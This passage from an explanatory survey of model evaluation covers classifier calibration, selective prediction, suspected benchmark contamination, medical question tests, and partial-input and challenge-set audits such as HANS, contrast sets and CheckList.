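If the answers in one bin have an average probability of 90 percent and 87 percent are correct, that bin's gap is 0.03. Over 279,925 Choice answers, Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.028, compared with 0.063 for Qwen and 0.208 for Gemma. Gemma's answers had an average probability of 93.6 percent, but 72.8 percent were correct.

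Jev's average calibration is good because of the tests on which it is usually right. Its calibration tended to be worse on datasets where its accuracy was lower, and its ECE reached 0.279 on Emotion. The error was nearly always overconfidence, so the probabilities are least reliable on the inputs where a user most needs a warning. Someone with a new kind of input would have to label a sample of it to find out how far to trust the probabilities.

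For yes-or-no questions, the result also depends on the cut-off, the probability above which an answer counts as yes. One dataset contains 116 messages, some with prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack an AI system. With a cut-off of 0.5, Jev flagged only half of the injections and no harmless messages. Yet its probabilities separated the two groups almost perfectly. Its AUROC was 0.982, which means that a randomly chosen injection had a 98.2 percent chance of receiving a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless message. On a set of unfair clauses from terms of service, Deußer and colleagues used 1,000 labelled examples to choose new cut-offs, which raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75 without any change to the model.

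If a system's probabilities are informative, it can use selective prediction, answering only when its confidence is high and leaving the other inputs to a person or a larger model. When Deußer and colleagues kept only the most confident half of Jev's answers on Banking77, accuracy rose from 79.7 to 96.3 percent, so the other half must have been only about 63 percent accurate. A system that gets one message in five wrong can therefore score in the high nineties if the score excludes the inputs it passed on. On ANLI, about one in eight answers was wrong even in the more confident half.

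### Did Jev see the answers in training?

MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with four options per question. Jev answers in a single step, without written working, and TypeSafe AI lists arithmetic among its weaknesses. Deußer and colleagues therefore expected mathematics, physics and other calculation-heavy subjects to be among its worst. Jev did score lower in those subjects on C-Eval, a similar collection in Chinese, with 81.4 percent correct against 84.9 for the others. On MMLU, however, it scored higher in them than in the others, with 96.0 percent in college mathematics and 99.0 in college physics.

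One possible explanation was that MMLU's calculation questions are simply easy. Qwen and Gemma served as a check, and both found them clearly harder than the other questions. The researchers then altered the 2,207 calculation-heavy items in two ways, with these results in percent:

| MMLU items | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other subjects, unaltered | 91.3 | 83.0 | 69.8 |
| Calculation-heavy, unaltered | 94.3 | 74.7 | 54.6 |
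| Calculation-heavy, options rotated | 94.3 | 74.4 | 55.1 |
| Calculation-heavy, question withheld | 31.5 | 35.1 | 30.4 |

Rotating the options moved every correct answer to a different letter. A model that had memorized the correct letters would have started to fail, but Jev's accuracy did not change. The researchers then removed the question and left only the subject and the four options. If Jev had memorized the correct option in each set, or could infer it from the options alone, its accuracy should have stayed high, but it fell to 31.5 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

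Neither alteration can distinguish between the two remaining explanations. Jev may have memorized the questions and the text of their answers, or it may be able to solve them in one step. In both cases its accuracy would stay high when the letters are changed and drop sharply when the question is removed. Changing the numbers would be a better test. If a car in one question covered 170 kilometres in two hours instead of 150, the memorized answer of 75 kilometres per hour would be wrong, while a system that divides would get 85. Deußer and colleagues left this experiment to future work and consider exposure to MMLU in training the most plausible explanation.

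The Chinese results fit that view. Jev's accuracy is 12.9 points lower on C-Eval than on MMLU in the calculation-heavy subjects, but 6.4 points lower in the others. An ability to calculate should not depend so much on the language of the exam. However, the two exams differ in other ways, and nobody outside TypeSafe AI can determine whether the view is correct without Jev's training data.

Contamination is easier to demonstrate in models that write text. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, after an audit in which every leading model tested could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports that Gemini 3 Flash recited such details when given only a task's ID number. *BYOB* describes reproduced fixes that matched the originals down to variable names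 and comments. Jev cannot recite anything, so researchers have to infer what it has memorized from its pattern of right and wrong answers.

The same doubt applies to the film reviews, because IMDB and SST-2 are also old and widely copied English datasets. If Jev was trained on their items, the scores wouldn't support even the most modest claim about the system. Qwen's identical score on IMDB doesn't remove the doubt, since Qwen may have been trained on the reviews too. TypeSafe AI dislikes public benchmarks and uses a private test set. To keep the questions from leaking, it compares Jev on that set only with open-weight models. But outsiders cannot check the results, and the company itself warns that they probably favour its own models.

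### A second evaluation, on medical questions

*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compares Jev with GPT-6 Sol, a much more expensive OpenAI model that can reason in text before it answers. The study ran GPT-6 Sol with and without this reasoning to see how much of any difference between the two models the reasoning could explain. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

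| Test | Items | Jev | GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 500 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 76.6 |
| MetaMedQA (medical exam questions) | 1,373 | 74.8 | 82.7 | 80.7 |
| DiagnosisArena (published case reports) | 915 | 59.8 | 82.4 | 79.2 |
| NEJM Case Challenges (hospital cases) | 34 | 61.8 | 82.4 | 76.5 |

Deußer and colleagues had also used PubMedQA, with their own wording and twice as many questions, and found a score of 78.7 percent, so the score does not seem to depend much on how the questions are worded. Jev did about as well as GPT-6 Sol when the answer was in a short text, but far worse when it had to combine the details of a long case. Reasoning explains little of this gap, because GPT-6 Sol did almost as well without it. DiagnosisArena differs somewhat from an ordinary test, because its creators removed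 cases that language models solved easily and based the wrong options on reasoning models' errors. These choices could have helped or hurt either system.

Among answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 0.9, 93.4 percent were correct on the MetaMedQA exam questions but only 75.9 percent on DiagnosisArena. A hospital that set its cut-off on exam questions and then used Jev on real cases would accept nearly four times as many errors as it expected. Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol on the exam questions, with an ECE of 0.063 against 0.146, but this did not make it more useful there. When each model answered only the questions on which it was most confident, about half of the total, both were about 94 percent accurate. Selective prediction depends on how well a model ranks its answers, and GPT-6 Sol's probabilities were too high but still ranked its answers usefully.

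MetaMedQA also contains questions with no answer, including 100 about an organ that does not exist. Each question offers the option "I don't know or cannot answer". For the fictional organ, Jev chose that option ten times, "None of the above" 38 times and a specific medical answer 52 times. Across all 162 questions for which "I don't know" was correct, Jev chose it 10.5 percent of the time and GPT-6 Sol with reasoning 8.6 percent. Neither model was warned that some questions were unanswerable, and a student in an exam might guess too. But nobody could have predicted how Jev would handle questions about a fictional organ from its score of 86.5 percent on the ordinary questions.

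### When one decision leads to the next

These tests treat each question separately. In a larger program, one decision often changes the situation for the next, so Deußer and colleagues also had Jev play five text-based games, choosing one action at a time. In Blackjack, where the visible cards determine the best move, it chose correctly 90.0 percent of the time. In BabyAI-Text, a game of finding and moving objects on a grid, it completed only 20.8 percent of its missions. It went forward on 64 percent of its steps, and after the first step, 96 percent of those moves ran into an object or a wall. The next request listed the most recent observations, but Jev usually went forward again.

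In another game, FrozenLake, the player must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. Jev moved towards the goal in all but two of 4,354 decisions, although moving away would have been safer in about half of them. The rules in the request explained how a player can slip. When the researchers instead wrote next to each option where the move could end, most of the problem disappeared. Jev could choose between stated consequences but didn't work them out from the rules, and a test whose questions include everything relevant would not reveal this.

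Qwen had scored lower than Jev on most of the 37 datasets, but in ALFWorld, a game of household tasks, it completed 54.5 percent of the games, while Jev completed 35.1 percent. A developer choosing a model for such tasks by the single-question scores would have picked Jev, the weaker model for them.

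## Audits that remove part of the input

Deußer and colleagues withheld the questions from MMLU to find out what Jev had memorized. Researchers more often use partial-input baselines to audit the test itself. If a model answers many items correctly without seeing the part that the task is about, other systems may not need to understand that part either.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) breaks the audit into four steps. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test item down to that part, train a model from scratch on the shortened training items, and score it on the shortened test items. They then compare this partial-input baseline's score with the majority-class rate, which is the score for always giving the most common label.

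### Inference without the premise

In natural language inference, the label describes how a hypothesis relates to a premise, so the hypothesis alone should not reveal it. For example, "Some men are playing a sport" follows from one photo caption and contradicts another. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone, using only their words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0 percent of the test items correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3 percent. On MultiNLI, the same method scored 53.9 percent on genres that appear in the training data and 52.3 percent on genres that don't, against about 35 percent for the most common label.

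The clues came from the shortcuts crowd workers used to turn a caption into a true, a possible and a false statement. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men, the true statement replaced the details with "at least three people", the possible one added that she was selling "to help provide for her family", and the false one inserted the word "not". The instructions may have encouraged such habits. Their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. Workers also seem to have produced true statements by deleting words. In 8.8 percent of the entailment pairs, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the other pairs.

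Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of audit on ten datasets with a neural network. They measured how strongly a word *w* gives away a label *l* by the share of its occurrences that carry that label:

$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

"Nobody" occurred 52 times in the SNLI hypotheses they analysed, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, and 88 percent of those hypotheses were contradictions. Most captions describe people doing something, so saying that the people are asleep is an easy way to contradict them. Still, no single word explains the 67 percent. Gururangan and colleagues found that none of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI appeared in more than 3.2 percent of its contradictions, so their classifier must have combined many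 clues.

The network beat the majority-class rate on six of the ten datasets. The table shows four of the ten, with scores in percent.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Majority class | Hypothesis only | Best published score with both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by crowd workers | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| SPR | Templates | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
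| Add-one RTE | Adjectives added to or removed from the premise | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |

On SPR, the network scored higher without the premise than any published system had with it. Many SPR hypotheses state that something was sentient or aware during an event. Experts are sentient and campaigns are not, so a system with some knowledge of the world can often answer without reading about the event. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this from spotting the word "nobody", although both produce a high baseline. In another dataset, FN+, the clue seems to have been bad grammar. Automatic word replacement had produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations", and these were usually labeled *not entailed*. Researchers can tell such cases apart only by reading the items.

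Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar artifacts in inference data that models wrote. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on another model's hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that different models write in similar ways.

### An argument test and its mirror image

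Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, or unstated assumptions. The system has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

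In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained BERT on this task 20 times. The best run scored 77.0 percent, about three points below people without training in the task, and the median was 71.2 percent. The result surprised them because an item like the one about Google seems to require knowledge of monopolies and search engines that nobody had given BERT.

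Niven and Kao looked for words that predicted the correct answer, and the strongest was "not". In 64 percent of all items, only one of the two warrants contained it, and in 61 percent of those cases that warrant was correct. A system that followed this cue and guessed on the other items would score about 57 percent (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). On the test items alone, where the cue was less reliable, it would score under 52 percent. BERT must therefore have used other cues as well, and Niven and Kao found weaker ones in words such as "is", "do" and "are".

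Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, which leaves no argument to understand, and its best run still scored 71.2 percent. The best run scored 75.0 percent with the reason added and 73.2 with the claim added instead. They added these gains of 3.8 and 2.0 points to 71.2, got 77.0, and concluded that cues explain BERT's entire performance. This sum is weak evidence because it combines the best runs of separately trained models. The median score fell with either addition, from 67.5 percent for the warrants alone to 57.4 with the reason and 50.3 with the claim.

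In their next, more convincing experiment, they gave each item a twin with the opposite claim and the opposite answer. For example, when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly and the reason stays the same, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. A system that ignores the claim picks the same warrant for both twins and is right on exactly one of them, so it must score 50 percent regardless of which cues it uses in the warrants. After training on the original items, BERT had a median score of 50.5 percent and a best score of 53.3 percent on a test made of these pairs, so it was hardly using the claim in these runs.

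Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That conclusion is fair for BERT as they trained it, on 1,210 items full of cues, but it doesn't show that BERT could not have learned the task from better data.

### Artifacts that no single part contains

If a partial-input baseline scores no better than chance, it is tempting to call the test sound. Feng and colleagues constructed a dataset to show why this does not follow. They put one code word in the premise (A, C or E) and another in the hypothesis (B, D or F), and let the combination determine the label:

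| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

In the most extreme version, these nine combinations are the whole dataset. A model that sees only the premise, say A, knows that the label is in the first row. But the row contains each label once, so the model can only guess. The same is true of the columns for a model that sees only the hypothesis. If *p* is the premise's code word, *h* the hypothesis's and *y* the correct label, then

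$$P(y\mid p)=P(y\mid h)=\tfrac{1}{3},\qquad P(y\mid p,h)=1$$

Both partial-input baselines stay at 33.3 percent, so the dataset passes the audit. But a model given both code words can score 100 percent by memorizing the table, without understanding anything.

SNLI contains milder patterns of this kind. In the same study, a BERT classifier scored 88.3 percent with both sentences and 70.1 percent with the hypothesis alone. When Feng and colleagues gave it the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6 percent, so the extra word solved about 15 percent of the items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the extra word was "camera". Similar training captions described children smiling at a camera, so the model answered "contradiction", which was correct. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the word looks useless to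 a human. Some people might make the same guess, but like the model, they would not know what this boy was doing.

### Multiple-choice questions without the question

In a similar audit of multiple-choice tests, the model sees the options but not the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer this way. The table shows its accuracy on questions it had not trained on.

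| Test | Expected from guessing (percent) | Options only (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and the trained model could apparently tell many of them from the right answer. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce such problems. It looked better than HellaSwag when its creators only prompted models with the options, but the trained model scored even higher on it than on the original. An audit's result depends on how hard the auditor tries. For example, Qwen3-4B scored only 23 percent on MMLU-Pro when prompted without this training.

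Larger models do well on the answer options alone, even without special training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the options for 1,000 questions from each of three tests. All twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC, the school science test. The models' written reasoning offers some evidence of how they did it. One used a shortcut, picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In other cases the models worked out what the question probably was and answered that. When they did this on ARC, the guessed question matched the meaning of the real one 83 percent of the time if the model's answer was right and 9 percent if it was wrong. Reconstructing a question from its options takes knowledge and some skill with language, so a high options-only score does not always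 mean the test is bad.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used this distinction to audit twelve tests. It counted an item as having a shortcut only if three strong models, by majority vote, answered it correctly without the question and the guessed question did not match the real one. This rule cut the share of suspect items on TruthfulQA from 83 to 6 percent. The lower figure may be too low, because the same audit found 47 percent of TruthfulQA's items online, and a model may have remembered a question rather than inferred it.

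The result of an audit can depend heavily on which model is used. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for judges and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options, eight times each in random order. Haiku chose correctly 38.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Ovcharov then removed every question that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4 percent, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3 percent, also without seeing the questions.

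A preference for certain positions can produce a misleading score here. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A 92 percent of the time, and A was correct more often than any other option. If *q_j* is how often a model picks position *j* and *k_j* is how often the correct answer is there, a model that ignores the content scores

$$\sum_{j} q_j k_j$$

For Llama this comes to 28.7 percent, almost all of its actual score of 29.2 percent. For GPT-5.6 it comes to 25.0 percent, so the other 26.5 points of its score must come from the content of the options.

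GPT-5.6 may be choosing options that are worded like Ukrainian law. In a question about what children under 14 may do independently, one option is "minor everyday transactions" and another is "various everyday transactions". Only the first is a phrase from the civil code. Ovcharov also checked for memorization, because the exam had been public since 2024. Gemini reproduced a hidden wrong option almost word for word in 8.6 percent of cases, but without the question it was no more accurate on those items than on the others. The format of the options also matters. On LEXam, another legal test, models scored no better than chance without the question, because the options only refer to numbered statements in the question, as in "i and iii".

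### From the test to the model

With the question visible, GPT-5.6 scored 95.8 percent on a sample of the filtered items. The audit shows that it could have found about half of the answers without the question, but not whether it did so when it had the question. A partial-input baseline is usually a different model from the one whose score is in doubt, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*.

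The two scores do limit how much of a system's performance the classifier's rules can explain. Suppose a system scored 99 percent on SNLI, where a hypothesis-only classifier scores 67. The system would get at least 32 of every 100 items right that the classifier got wrong, and the classifier's rules could not explain those. On GoldenSwag, where the options-only score is 93, a system that scored 99 percent might have only six such items per 100. The system might still get even these items right through a shortcut like the one with the camera, or through memorization.

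Gururangan and colleagues used their classifier to split SNLI's test set. ESIM, the NLI model from the MultiNLI experiments, scored 92.6 percent on the items the classifier got right and 71.3 percent on the rest. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But ESIM still solved most of the remaining items, and a model that used only the classifier's clues would have failed on nearly all of them.

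Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training a model to teaching a person, who has to rely on giveaways if the premises are cut off but may still learn the task properly from whole items. To test what models had learned, they took SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier got right, and rewrote the premises so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise put the girl in a green field, and the new one put her in the Sahara. The word-based classifier, which saw both sentences, got 16 percent of the 300 rewritten items right. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had trained on ordinary SNLI pairs and averaged about 73 percent. It did best when a contradiction became an entailment (90 percent) and worst when a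 neutral pair became an entailment (42 percent). So it generally used the premise, although other challenge sets, such as HANS, had shown that models trained on this kind of data also learn shortcuts.

Rewriting premises by hand is slow, and deleting them is risky because a model may behave strangely on incomplete inputs unlike any it saw in training. Elazar and colleagues instead replaced each premise with one from another item. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the correct label is *neutral*, and a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes a similar check that pairs each question with the options from another. A model that reads the questions should then score no better than chance.

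Elazar and colleagues found across ten datasets that how much models ignored part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. Higher accuracy did not guarantee that a model used more of the input. When they gave GPT-3 more worked examples, its accuracy on the ordinary test items rose, but it changed its answer less often when they swapped part of the input.

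## Test sets built to expose a suspected shortcut

Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises to see whether a model used them. Researchers who build challenge sets apply a similar idea to a whole test. They state the suspected shortcut as an exact rule, such as "answer 'contradiction' if the hypothesis contains 'not'", then write items that a system following it should nearly always get wrong.

A well-designed set also includes similar items on which the rule gives the right answer. Without them, a low score might only mean that such sentences are hard for the system. If the system does well on these items but badly on the ones where the rule fails, difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the low score.

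### Three shortcuts in HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) applied this design to natural language inference in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three rules that all lead to the answer "entailment".

| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis ... | Pair on which the rule is right | Pair on which the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
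| contains only words from the premise (word overlap) | The lawyer was advised by the actor. / The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| is an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. / Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. / The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. |

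Each rule is a special case of the one above it, because a complete unit of the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and such a run contains only words from the premise.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that systems would learn these rules because the rules work well on MultiNLI. Among its 392,702 training pairs, they counted 2,158 that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89 percent of the time when it applies. A test of 10,000 pairs with the same mix would contain about seven that contradict the rule, so a system could get all seven wrong and still score above 99 percent.

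The researchers wrote templates to get enough of these rare pairs. One template has the premise "The [noun] [preposition] the [second noun] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [second noun] [verb]". A program can fill it in to produce "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each of the three rules has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 pairs from each template, HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments.

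McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary to rule out other explanations for a system's answers. They used nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, because a system could reject a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" without using the premise. Some pairs also depend on a verb's grammar. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not mean that the doctor believed the lawyer, but a system might get this wrong if its training examples only used "believe" with a person as its object. For such pairs, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each relevant construction.

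They then tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The simplest, DA, matches words between the two sentences, ignoring their order. ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them phrase by phrase, following the sentence's grammar. BERT had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text before it was trained on MultiNLI. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so they counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

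| Model | MultiNLI | Rule right: overlap | Rule right: subsequence | Rule right: constituent | Rule wrong: overlap | Rule wrong: subsequence | Rule wrong: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT answered "entailment" to almost every HANS pair, so it was right on nearly all pairs where the rules work and wrong on most of the others. Its six scores average about 55 percent, close to what guessing between two labels would give, but guessing would also put each score near 50 percent.

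BERT did not always follow the rules. When the premise began "Unless the senators ran", it rejected the hypothesis "The senators ran" half of the time. But it never rejected a hypothesis that swapped the premise's subject and object, as in the example of the doctors visiting the lawyer. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) found that some other BERT-type models with similar MultiNLI scores did much better on such swaps. None of these models was right on even 1 percent of the pairs with "or", such as the premise "The actor helped the lawyers, or the managers stopped the author" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the lawyers".

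HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76 percent on HANS, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of them for failing very easy control questions. The average on MultiNLI in an earlier study was 92 percent. Three linguists averaged 97 percent on HANS. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75 percent) and the other pairs (77 percent), so they apparently did not use the three rules.

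### Edits that should and should not change the answer

HANS consists of new sentences, but many other sets consist of edited versions of existing items. Some edits leave the correct answer the same and others change it, so a system can fail by reacting to a change that doesn't matter or by overlooking one that does. Testing for only one of these faults can be misleading. For example, a program that calls every review positive will never change its answer because of a spelling mistake, but it will also miss every edit that makes a positive review negative.

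Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, tested for both. They sorted 100 mistakes by a leading MultiNLI model into types and wrote programs that produced large numbers of items for the most common ones. One of these "stress tests" adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. Since the addition is always true, it leaves the correct label as it was. In logical notation, where *p* is the premise, *h* the hypothesis and ⊤ a statement that is always true,

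$$(p\Rightarrow h\wedge\top)\;\Longleftrightarrow\;(p\Rightarrow h)$$

The model's accuracy fell from 74.2 to 39.5 percent. The suspected shortcut was to answer "contradiction" when an item contains "not", a known artifact of such data. But Naik and colleagues found no increase in mistaken "contradiction" answers, so the test apparently exposed a different weakness from the one it was built to expose. The models answered "neutral" more often instead, probably because the added words made the sentences less alike.

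In another of their tests, a program replaced one word in each sentence with its opposite to make pairs such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", so the right answer is always "contradiction". The model that was misled by a meaningless addition got 15.1 percent right on this test, and most of the errors by all the models tested were "entailment".

The programs that make such tests can get the labels wrong. For the opposites, at least two of three annotators chose "contradiction" on only 86 of 100 sampled pairs. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit test items by hand instead. A contrast set is a group of slightly edited versions of one test item. The edits usually change the correct label but keep most of the wording, including any artifacts. For example, changing "gags are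 copious" to "gags are hilarious", along with a few similar edits, made a negative film review positive. The experts did not see a model's answers while editing, so they did not choose edits because a model failed on them.

Gardner and colleagues edited 488 IMDB reviews. BERT's accuracy was 93.8 percent on the original test and 84.2 percent on the edited reviews, while people scored 94.3 and 93.9 percent on samples of the two. The researchers also measured consistency, which is like worst-case accuracy, except that the edits usually change the correct label. A contrast set, made up of an original and its edits, counts as correct only if the system gets all of them right. BERT's consistency on the reviews was 77.8 percent. A model that always gave both versions of a review the same answer would have a consistency of zero, however accurate it was on the originals.

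CheckList, a method and software tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues presented in 2020, covers both kinds of edit. Their paper is also called *Beyond Accuracy* but is unrelated to the 2026 paper. CheckList borrows from software testing and has three types of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple items that check one ability, invariance tests require the answer to stay the same after an edit, and directional tests require it to change in a certain way, or at least not in the wrong direction. The table shows how often two models, BERT and RoBERTa, failed one test of each type. BERT had scored 92.7 percent on SST-2, the film-review sentences, and RoBERTa had scored 94.8 percent.

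| Type | Example | Requirement | BERT failures (percent) | RoBERTa failures (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Invariance | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" in a message to an airline | Same answer | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Directional | "You are lame." added to a message to an airline | Not noticeably more positive | 0.0 | 13.2 |

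The models' accuracy on the ordinary test differed by two points, but they differed greatly in how they handled "but it wasn't". Some of the other failures are less informative. Both models usually failed to call sentences like "The company is Australian" neutral, but SST-2 has no neutral label. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds, though nobody had trained the models to produce probabilities in that range.

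RoBERTa scored 91.3 percent on the ordinary test of whether two questions ask the same thing, but it failed on pairs that switch between active and passive voice. It labeled 98.6 percent of pairs as different when they meant the same, such as "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" When the switch changed the meaning, as in "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", it labeled every pair as duplicates.

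### Planted shortcuts and automatic searches

All of these sets depend on someone suspecting the right shortcut. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* by planting their own shortcuts in the training data. In one experiment, BERT had to classify short messages by four emotions. The researchers inserted the word "honestly" into every excitement message, two thirds of the joy messages, a third of the amusement messages and none of the neutral ones. After training on these messages, BERT scored 91.4 percent on test messages with the same pattern. It scored 20.3 percent on test messages with the pattern reversed, less than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

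A shortcut can be a writing style as well as a single word. Zhou and colleagues also had a language model rewrite messages in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway and tied each style to certain emotions. BERT's accuracy fell from 73.7 percent to 18.7 percent when they reversed the link. They tested Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters too, and found that larger models were not always more robust. These experiments show that models can learn such shortcuts, but the planted links were stronger than most links in real data.

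For real datasets, a language model can do the suspecting. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had one read unlabelled MultiNLI items and propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any item. They kept the patterns that went with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. One was the word "never", for which the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high as without it. A link in the data does not prove that a model uses it, so they then had a language model edit items to remove a pattern while keeping the relationship between the sentences, and measured the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label *y*:

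$$\Delta p=p(y\mid x_{\text{edited}})-p(y\mid x_{\text{original}})$$

If the probability fell significantly on average, they concluded that the classifier relied on the pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa on six. BERT's nine included forms of word overlap and negation that people had already found. The patterns tied to contradiction that misled BERT did not affect RoBERTa, although both had trained on the same data. When the task was to judge the opinion in film reviews, the same check found no pattern that the classifier relied on. This is some evidence that high scores on SST-2 and IMDB do not come from shortcuts, but the check covered only the patterns that the language model proposed.

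### How current models do

Developers of large models rarely report results on these sets. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that, of the major model releases up to then, only GPT-3's included a score on any inference test. Most known HANS results therefore come from smaller or older models.

HANS is still hard for small models. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, which has about one billion parameters, scored 52.3 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Amplifying a few parts of the network that help it process sentence structure raised the score to 54.9 percent at most. Madaan and colleagues tested six larger models, with up to 405 billion parameters. These also did rather poorly without worked examples in the prompt, but a single example improved their accuracy considerably, and the largest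 models did best. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers found almost no overlap between HANS and the data they used to train two similar models.

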